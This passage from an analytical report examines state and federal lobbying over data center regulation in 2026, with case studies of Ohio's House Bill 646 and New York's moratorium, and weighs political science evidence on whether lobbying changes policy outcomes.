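The years 2025 and 2026 are useful to compare because the governor and the main industry groups were the same in both. The coalition lobbied heavily in 2026 and still lost. Assemblymember Diane Papan, who wrote two of the bills, said legislators now faced voters who wanted no data centers at all and towns threatening bans. An approaching election made those complaints harder to ignore.

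Lobbyists may still have won easier terms in the August compromise, since a bill can lose its most expensive provisions before it becomes law. Spending reports don't show whether this happened, so a researcher would have to compare the drafts and obtain the groups' letters, as Shimel did for the Ratepayer Protection Act.

### Ohio's House Bill 646

Ohio's House Bill 646 originally would have created a commission to study data centers. The Ohio House (2026) listed farmland, noise, water and energy among its concerns. The House passed the bill 97–0 on March 18, 2026, according to the Ohio Township Association's *House Bill 646*.

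A joint committee then held a few weeks of hearings, and legislators replaced the study with nearly 50 pages of regulation. WCPO, a Cincinnati television station, reported that the new version would create a separate electricity rate class intended to make data centers pay for the power plants and wires they need. It would also cap local tax abatements at 50% and require cooling systems that reuse their water. The most disputed provision would cut the state sales tax break for new projects from 100% to 50%.

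The tax break cost Ohio $1.6 billion in 2025, 11 times what officials had forecast, according to Signal Ohio, a nonprofit news organization. Governor Mike DeWine responded by freezing it for new projects about a month before the bill came up for a final decision. Because of the freeze, a bill that halved the tax break would also have brought it back.

If a company buys $1 billion of servers, its savings on Ohio's 5.75% state sales tax depend on whether it already has a contract with the state.

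| Buyer | Before the freeze | During the freeze | Under House Bill 646 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New developer without a contract | $57.5 million | Nothing | About $29 million |
| Amazon, Google or Meta under its existing contract | $57.5 million | $57.5 million | $57.5 million |

*Ohio's biggest data centers secured decades of tax breaks* (2026) explains that the three largest companies are protected because they signed statewide agreements between 2014 and 2018. The agreements cover anything they build in Ohio for up to 40 years if they meet certain investment targets. State Senator Kent Smith told WCPO that ending new tax breaks entirely would leave 76% of the market unaffected. A 50% cut could therefore save the state at most about 12% of the cost of the tax breaks, or about $190 million a year at the 2025 level.

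Using Ohio's disclosure records, Signal Ohio found at least 51 lobbyists working for the Data Center Coalition and its members while the joint committee was still at work. Google had 19 and Meta had 14, together nearly two thirds of the total. At least 19 law and lobbying firms had registered to lobby for companies that build data centers, according to the state's records.

In October, *Ohio data center legislation drew hordes of lobbyists* (Tobias and Zuckerman, 2026) reported that employers had hired hundreds of lobbyists to influence the legislation. This second count is much larger than 51, probably because it includes lobbyists for anyone with an interest in the legislation, on either side. It doesn't mean that hundreds of people worked full time against one bill. Ohio lobbyists report in four-month periods, so the records don't show whether someone worked on House Bill 646 before or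 after it stalled, or for how long.

Google and Meta had many lobbyists in Ohio but don't appear in California's filings as lobbying directly on data centers. One state's filings are therefore not enough to tell whether the companies generally lobby on the subject themselves or leave it to their trade associations.

Some of the Ohio lobbyists have close ties to state leaders. Amazon's lobbyists include Michael Hall, DeWine's former chief of staff, and Aligned Data Centers hired Brenton Temple, who managed DeWine's 2022 campaign. One of Google's lobbyists used to be in business with House Speaker Matt Huffman's current chief of staff. Signal Ohio notes that such ties are legal and common. DeWine still froze the tax break, although the freeze did not affect Amazon's existing contract.

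The negotiations collapsed late on June 10, the day after the Senate's first hearing on the bill (Donaldson, 2026, *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?*). The immediate reason was that House members objected to extending the tax break (Donaldson, 2026, *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers*). Other critics thought the regulations were too weak. The think tank Policy Matters Ohio published its objections on June 9 in Bryden's *Data center bill falls short* (2026).

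Bill Blessing, a Republican state senator, put more weight on lobbying. He told reporters in November that if the debate stalled again, industry might be to blame, because business and labor together were "very formidable". But he expected reform to come eventually, "even if there is an army of lobbyists".

These explanations are compatible, since lobbyists could have encouraged the House members who objected, but the records contain no evidence that they did. According to the Ohio House witness list, the Data Center Coalition testified as an "interested party", a label for witnesses who neither support nor oppose a bill, when the bill was still a proposed study. Its members' interests also differed. If the bill failed, Amazon, Google and Meta could keep their full tax break and avoid the new rules, but a developer without a contract might have accepted the rules to recover half of the exemption.

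Both legislative leaders have since left open passing a bill before the session ends in December. Huffman told a reporter that House Bill 646 "was a good bill" that might need some changes (The Highland County Press' *Will Ohio lawmakers pass data center legislation during lame duck?*). A rival bill from Blessing and Smith, which had its first hearing in November, would end new sales tax breaks from October 2027. Governor-elect Amy Acton wants a moratorium unless developers meet conditions on costs, union labor and the environment. The industry could therefore face tougher terms in 2027 than those that failed in June.

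### New York's moratorium

Environmental groups and their allies in New York's legislature first wanted to pause construction of the largest data centers for three years (Food & Water Watch's *NY State Legislators and Advocates Demand AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). On June 1, 2026, legislators introduced the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which shortened the proposed pause to one year. It passed three days later, 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*).

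The Act would stop the state's environmental agency from issuing permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* notes that projects under construction are exempt. The federal moratorium bills are broader and would halt projects already under way. The Act would also require separate electricity rates and environmental assessments, and those requirements would outlast the pause.

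Opponents campaigned against the idea of a moratorium, though they had little time to respond to the final text. WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) described a lobbying push by groups that said it would lead to job losses and make regulation unpredictable. Smythe Anderson, who leads the Digital Power Network, which represents bitcoin miners and digital infrastructure companies, argued that large projects already needed many permits and that a moratorium would signal to investors that the state was "not open for business". The head of the economic development agency in Genesee County, where a developer has proposed a $19.4 billion data center, also objected.

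On the other side, NY Renews, a coalition of nearly 400 environmental, labor and community groups, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill. The coalition's size is evidence of broad support but only weak evidence of how much its members lobbied, since many may have only joined.

Governor Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the bill that summer. Instead, on July 14, she issued Executive Order 62, which imposed a moratorium without the legislature. Some news reports wrongly said she had signed the Act. The order requires the environmental agency to pause, for up to a year, its review of incomplete permit applications for data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* explains that another agency will meanwhile study the environmental effects of data centers in general.

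The order is weaker than the bill because it would not delay a new 30-megawatt data center, as the bill would, and because a governor can withdraw an order more easily than the legislature can repeal a law. But Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported that Hochul would also seek to repeal the state's sales tax exemptions for data centers, which would cost companies money long after the pause ended. When asked about the Genesee County project, the governor's staff said they expected the order to affect projects that still needed certain environmental permits.

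Opponents failed to prevent a statewide moratorium, the outcome they most wanted to avoid. They may have helped raise the cutoff from 20 to 50 megawatts, but no published evidence shows why Hochul chose the higher number. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reported that the governor used executive authority while negotiating over the broader legislation, so lobbyists had good reason to keep working after losing on the moratorium.

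New York could also impose a moratorium more easily than most states because it has almost no large data centers (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*). Few workers or towns there depend on the industry, so few voters would notice a pause. But developers' requests for grid connections totaled nearly 12 gigawatts in May, according to the law firm Linklaters, about as much as 120 typical hyperscale centers would use.

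Supporters of the legislature's version are still pressing Hochul to sign it, and state Senator Kristen Gonzalez, one of its sponsors, spoke at a rally on December 2 (Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

### Whether other states are similar

The three cases show that the industry can lose in state capitals, as it did in California in 2026 and in New York. They also show that hiring many lobbyists does not guarantee that a bill will fail, and that a group with a small budget can still have influence. The Data Center Coalition spent only $60,000 in California, but its members include some of the state's most important taxpayers, and legislators know that without a lobbyist telling them.

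These three state cases can't show how often lobbying succeeds. Linklaters counted more than 300 data center bills across the country, and these states stand out because their bills attracted attention. Companies may succeed most often with bills that die in committee before any reporter looks at the filings. If so, a sample of well-known fights would miss those successes and understate the industry's influence.

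None of the three states is comparable to Virginia, where the industry is already a major employer and taxpayer. Ohio comes closest, with about 200 data centers, and its bill was the one that stalled. That may be because an established industry is harder to regulate, but many other differences between Ohio and New York could also explain it, including which party controls the legislature.

Governors also influenced the results more than a count of lobbyists would suggest. Newsom first vetoed water reporting and later signed it, DeWine froze the tax break without waiting for legislators, and Hochul acted while a bill was pending. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium before New York's did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project with strong local support, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*. Hochul and Mills made opposite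 choices on similar proposals, and a local dispute over one project seems to explain Mills's choice better than lobbying totals would.

Adding more states would help only if researchers accounted for why companies lobby. California's data center lobbying increased as its bills became more likely to pass. If companies elsewhere behave the same way, the states with the most lobbying will often be those about to adopt strict laws. A simple comparison of states could then make lobbying look ineffective even if it had weakened every bill.

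## Whether lobbying changes policy: theory, data and experiments

Nobody appears to have measured the effects of the data center lobbying of 2025 and 2026, so the evidence comes from other issues. The best studies find that lobbying has small effects on whether proposals become law and that donations clearly affect who gets a meeting. Research gives little support to the idea that the side with the most money or lobbyists usually wins. Researchers know least about the early stages, such as drafting, where lobbyists may matter most.

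### Three accounts of what lobbyists do

Many theories treat lobbying as an exchange in which a group gives a legislator something useful for reelection, usually campaign money, and gets votes or other favors in return. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) point out that no court would enforce such a deal, so either side could break it. The sums are also oddly small; in one study they cite, farm groups supposedly bought votes by giving only $180 more during debate on the 1985 farm bill.

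Other theories treat lobbying as persuasion. Lobbyists often know things that legislators don't, such as what a bill would cost a factory or how voters at home would react to it. They also have a reason to slant this information, so legislators must decide whom to believe. But lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If they mainly wanted to change minds, they would concentrate on undecided legislators.

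Hall and Deardorff explain this habit by treating lobbying as a subsidy. Legislators care about more issues than their staff can handle. A lobbyist with the same goal can supply research, counts of likely votes and draft amendments. This help lets the legislator do more but doesn't change the legislator's opinion.

Suppose a legislator's staff has 100 hours a month and spends 20 of them on data centers. A lobbyist gives them a finished speech that would have taken 10 hours to write. The office now has the equivalent of 110 hours. If it divides them as before, data centers get two of the extra hours and unrelated issues get the other eight. An office that already spent 60 hours on data centers would put six of the 10 extra hours into them, so the lobbyist gets three times as much extra work on data centers from the stronger ally.

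A lobbyist can get more done by making the help depend on the office's own effort. If the lobbyist adds half an hour for every hour the staff works on data centers, and the staff still works 20 hours, the issue gets 30 hours of work instead of 22. Hall and Deardorff compare this arrangement to a matching grant. They think most lobbying resembles a matching grant because an office usually has to assign its own staff before it can use a lobbyist's help.

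The three accounts imply different results when the number of groups doubles.

| Account | Whom lobbyists should approach most | Likely result of twice as many groups |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Legislators whose votes are in doubt | Votes move toward the side that offers more, unless the other side matches it |
| Persuasion | Undecided legislators | Groups with new information change some minds, but groups that repeat a familiar argument don't |
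| Subsidy | Strong allies, especially committee leaders | Allies on each side push more bills and amendments, but few legislators change their position |

Congress took up more data center bills as lobbying grew, which fits the subsidy account. But the bills also attracted lobbyists, so the pattern is weak evidence for any theory. Hall and Deardorff don't claim that lobbyists only help their allies. For example, when manufacturers sent House leaders a narrower definition for the Ratepayer Protection Act, they may have both informed the leaders of a problem and saved the staff some drafting.

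The subsidy account also explains why legislators make time for groups that have little money and no campaign fund. An environmental group with good data on water use can help a sympathetic legislator as much as a utility can.

### What clients pay lobbyists for

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) tested whether lobbyists' contacts or their expertise mattered more, using federal filings from 1999 to 2008, which named about 37,000 lobbyists. The paper counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had given to that politician's campaign, and as an expert if the lobbyist worked on a narrow range of issues.

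Lobbyists tended to follow their contacts. If a legislator moved from a health care committee to a defense committee, lobbyists connected to that legislator became more likely to work on defense. Someone who sold only knowledge of health care would have had no reason to switch. Expertise still mattered to some extent. Experts were more likely than other lobbyists to have ties to politicians of the opposite party, which makes sense if politicians wanted reliable information from people they would normally avoid.

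Clients paid more for both qualities, but more consistently for connections. These prices measure what clients valued, not whether the lobbying changed policy, since a company could easily overpay for a well-known former official.

Bertrand and colleagues also found that when Congress became busy with an issue, specialists in it didn't earn more, and lobbyists who had not specialized in it moved in. This fits the signs that many established lobbyists added data centers to their existing work. If so, the growth in lobbying brought less new expertise to Congress than one would expect from the number of groups.

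### How often the richer side won

Most research and reporting on lobbying concentrates on famous fights, which are unlikely to be typical. To avoid this bias, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew organizations at random from federal lobbying records, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, some obscure, which the researchers followed for about four years, starting in 1999. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials.

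The researchers then grouped the participants into 214 "sides" by the outcome they wanted, and compared the resources of opposing sides.

| Resource | Issues compared | How often the side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Allies at the top of government | 31 | 45% |

None of these results differs statistically from a 50–50 split. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the split should be more like 80–20, "or at least 60/40". Their data rule out 80–20, but 64 issues are too few to rule out 60–40. If the bigger spender won 60% of the time, a sample of this size would show 52% or less about one time in 10. Money could therefore give a modest advantage that the study was too small to detect.

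Money and success are weakly linked for two main reasons. Rich and poor groups often want the same thing, so a small charity wins whenever its corporate allies do. Spending by one side also prompts the other to spend more. Baumgartner and colleagues cite research finding that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's most powerful lobbies, struggled to get its way because the issues that united its members also tended to unite their opponents.

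Defending existing policy predicted success much better than money did. After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten issues. Even a rich and popular coalition could fail to change it. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign to repeal a 3% federal tax on phone service. Nearly 100 groups supported repeal, and nobody organized against it. The House passed the bill in May 2000 with only two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities, an election was approaching, and the bill died. The Ratepayer Protection Act followed a similar path, although senators openly opposed it.

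Money may still matter when defenders of the status quo win, because earlier lobbying may have produced the existing policy. Ohio's long-term tax agreements with its largest data center companies, for instance, predate the public backlash. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, some of whom worked on the study of 98 issues, argue that business groups do well when nobody opposes them or when their opponents "can’t fight every battle". By that reasoning, the industry may have had more influence when few groups lobbied on data centers than it does now.

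Another study seems to contradict the finding on money. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page recorded the positions of 30 leading interest groups and 10 industries on more than 2,000 policy questions. These positions predicted policy substantially better than public opinion did.

Both studies can be right because Gilens and Page compared powerful groups with the public, while Baumgartner and colleagues compared opposing sides of a lobbying fight. If most fights have wealthy groups on both sides, the richer side can lose half the time while ordinary voters still have little say. The dispute over which customers the Ratepayer Protection Act should cover, for example, had technology companies on one side and steelmakers on the other.

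### Small effects that are worth a lot

The closest study to the data center dispute is *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015), which examined 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. Kang tracked individual policies instead of bills because Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another. For example, a tax credit for solar power failed as part of an energy bill and then became law in the financial bailout.

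Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. A single group would have had to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 percentage points, even if nobody else lobbied. Competing groups canceled out about 20% of each other's direct effects.

Yet the average return on lobbying was between 137% and 152%, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group with a stake in it. Raising the chance of getting $500 million by 1.2 percentage points is worth $6 million, twice the $3 million the lobbying cost.

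The same arithmetic shows why companies would lobby on data centers even if they expected to have little influence. If a federal rule would cost the industry $1 billion, reducing its chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points would be worth $500,000, about what the Data Center Coalition spent on all its federal lobbying in the spring of 2026. Heavy spending is therefore good evidence that a lot of money is at stake, but not that lobbying works well.

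Kang's estimates depend on strong assumptions. To estimate how much each group spent on each policy, Kang assumed that groups spend on a policy until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. If companies lobby out of habit or fear, the real returns could be lower. Kang also grouped the main energy companies and associations into four coalitions and did not treat environmental groups as major players, which would be hard to justify in a study of data centers.

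The estimates cover only introduced policies. Kang (2015) acknowledges in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* that interest groups may also shape which policies Congress discusses. Their presence in Washington could deter legislators from proposing a policy, and the estimates would not capture that effect.

Some lobbying may have larger effects than Kang's average. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research finding that, on a major 2009 climate bill, companies that expected to lose money lobbied significantly more effectively than those that expected to gain. This fits the advantage that Baumgartner and colleagues found for defenders of existing policy, though the finding comes from one bill.

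### What experiments have found

An experiment can separate the effect of lobbying from the reasons groups choose to lobby. Researchers randomly choose which legislators a group will lobby, so any later difference between those legislators and the others is probably due to the lobbying.

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman used this method with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, in the summer of 2013. The group emailed 191 House offices to ask for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who wanted to attend was a local campaign donor. The email described the attendees as "local campaign donors" to a third of the offices and as "local constituents" to the rest.

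| Who attended for the office | Told the visitors were donors (64 offices) | Told they were constituents (127 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including the two above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they were about five times as likely to meet the member or the chief of staff. The ratio comes from small counts (eight offices versus three), so its exact size is uncertain, but a gap this wide would rarely occur by chance.

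The experiment reveals little about what donors gained from the meetings. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and the House never voted on it. If the results also apply to larger donors, the AI industry's election spending may have made it easier to reach senior officials, but that wouldn't prove the spending changed any votes.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested persuasion more directly. Between 2016 and 2018, the researchers worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and randomly chose which legislators would receive policy research on which proposals. In one of the four experiments, a disabled veteran briefed legislators in person on veterans' bills. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges sent research by email, and in one experiment also by mail. The researchers then checked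 whether legislators cosponsored the bills or supported the proposals on Twitter.

None of the four experiments found a significant effect, and the estimates ranged from zero to a 1.4-percentage-point drop in support. In the veterans' experiment, a legislative staff member gave the same information to other legislators, and their support appeared to rise. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists, which is plausible, and an earlier experiment in the same legislature found a similar rise. But in the veterans' experiment, the staff member's effect after adjusting for differences among the bills was 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, which could easily be due to chance.

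The experiments also tested only a narrow kind of lobbying. The proposals were mostly finished when legislators received the research, so the lobbyists had little chance to influence their wording. Many legislators may have ignored the emails. Under the subsidy account, lobbyists don't expect to convert many legislators, so their failure to do so isn't evidence against that account.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of lobbying depends on who does it and where. Camp and colleagues cite one that found no effect on state legislators from phone calls by an interest group's employee, but some evidence that calls from constituents had one. In another, lobbyists who took legislative staff to dinner changed legislators' positions, but those who met staff at the capitol did not. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller 2022) lists Daniel Bergan's 2009 field experiment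 on grassroots lobbying among the studies that found an influence on politicians' behavior.

Federal lobbying reports leave out grassroots campaigns, so local opponents of data centers may be using one of the more effective methods, mobilizing constituents, without appearing in POLITICO's count.

### Why heavy lobbying and defeat can go together

Outside experiments, the effect of lobbying is hard to measure because groups choose when to lobby. A company has little reason to fight a bill that will probably die. It spends heavily when a bill might pass, so the bills with the most lobbying against them can be the ones most likely to become law.

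This can be misleading. For example, an industry might face 200 harmful bills, half of which have almost no chance of passing.

| | Weak threats | Serious threats |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bills | 100 | 100 |
| Bills that would pass without lobbying | 5 | 60 |
| Industry spending per bill | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Bills that actually pass | 4 | 40 |
| Bills that lobbying stops | 1 | 20 |

Someone who saw only spending and results would notice that bills with heavy lobbying against them passed 10 times as often as the others. Lobbying would look useless or even harmful to the industry, although it stopped 20 serious bills. Lobbying could have had a similar hidden effect in California in 2026, when the industry lobbied more and lost.

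Lobbying can also look more powerful than it is, because groups sometimes join campaigns that are already about to succeed. Kalla and Broockman describe the same problem with campaign money, which often goes to politicians who already agree with the donor.

Federal lobbying can also depend on state policy. In *State Policy and Lobbying in a Federal System*, Kim, Urpelainen and Yang (2020) studied federal lobbying on renewable energy by U.S. electric utilities from 1998 to 2012. They argue that state policies supporting renewable energy reduce what both supporters and opponents can gain from lobbying Washington. Similarly, a utility whose state already has strict rules for data centers may care little about a federal bill that asks states to consider such rules, so its silence on the bill wouldn't mean that it lacked influence.

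Researchers can sometimes get around these problems without an experiment. Bertrand and colleagues used legislators' moves between committees, which changed the value of a lobbyist's contacts for reasons that often had little to do with the lobbyist. A study of data center lobbying would need something similar, such as an unexpected change in who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Did lobbying hold off a national moratorium?

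In the article that reported the doubling, Cama wrote that lobbying had not stopped officials from acting on data centers but was "at least keeping national moratorium demands at bay". Its main evidence for this effect is that congressional leaders in both parties had not endorsed a national halt. They could also have held back because few members of Congress had ever wanted one.

The case for the rival explanation is strong. The House moratorium bill has only 15 sponsors and would need 218 votes if every member took part. Even the Sierra Club hasn't endorsed a moratorium. President Trump has praised data center builders as "real doers", so supporters might also need a two-thirds majority to override a veto. Republicans chair the committees that would have to approve the bill, and most of them want more data centers, so lobbyists didn't need to persuade them to oppose a halt.

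The timing supports the same conclusion. In March, before the quarter that POLITICO counted, the Associated Press called the proposal unlikely to advance. Most legislation of any kind also fails. Of the 538 energy policies that Kang studied, 72% never got out of committee and 8% became law.

How much credit lobbyists deserve for a bill's failure depends heavily on how likely the bill was to pass without lobbying. In the invented example, 60 of the 100 serious threats failed, and lobbying stopped a third of those. Suppose instead that a moratorium bill has a 2% chance of passing without lobbying and a 1% chance with it. Out of 100 such bills, 99 would fail, and 98 of those would have failed anyway. Lobbying would have halved each bill's chance of passing but caused only about 1% of the failures.

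Still, there are reasons to take POLITICO's claim seriously. Support for a moratorium extended beyond the Democratic Party's left wing to Frank Pallone, and majorities of state legislators in New York and Maine voted for one. If Democrats in Congress have similar views and face similar voters, lobbying might help explain why so few have signed on to the federal bill. But the bill also makes broad demands about AI itself, which could put off members who would support a simple pause.

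Lobbying may also have worked before anyone introduced a bill. As the Data Center Coalition expanded its lobbying in 2025, some members of Congress may have decided that a moratorium wasn't worth pursuing, for the reasons Kang gives. Such decisions leave no votes or amendments to study, so this version of the claim is the hardest to disprove.

On the public evidence, low initial support is the better explanation. Lobbying could have reduced that support further, but nobody has shown that it did. The number of groups that lobbied against the moratorium is also unknown. Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin record the positions groups take on bills, and Butler and Miller used those records in their study. A similar federal record would at least show how many groups opposed the moratorium.

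The best evidence would be members' positions before and after lobbyists contacted them. POLITICO's claim would be much stronger if offices were interested in a moratorium in March and lost interest after meeting with the industry, but if they were never interested, the rival explanation would be right. Lobbying reports name only the House or Senate, not individual members, so a researcher would need calendars, private vote counts or candid interviews with staff.

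An easier test would be to compare the number of cosponsors on the moratorium with the number on other ambitious bills that came from the same sponsors but attracted little lobbying. If those bills also had about 15 House sponsors, lobbying probably made little difference. If they had 60, something specific to data centers must have discouraged members, and lobbying would be a leading possible explanation.

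If sponsors reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, it will offer another opportunity to test whether lobbying affects support for it. Any opponents of data centers who won seats in November will have taken public positions during their campaigns. If they support a moratorium and the number of sponsors rises despite continued lobbying, that would suggest the main obstacle was who held the seats. If members who campaigned for a halt decline to sponsor one after meeting with the industry, lobbying would be a more likely cause, although pressure from party leaders could have the same effect.

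An advocacy group could also run an experiment like the one with CREDO Action. It could randomly choose which undecided House offices would hear from constituents who want a moratorium, then compare sponsorship of the bill between the offices that were contacted and those that weren't. A higher rate among the contacted offices would show that some members are open to a moratorium, which the rival explanation makes unlikely, but it wouldn't show that industry lobbyists had been keeping them from supporting one.
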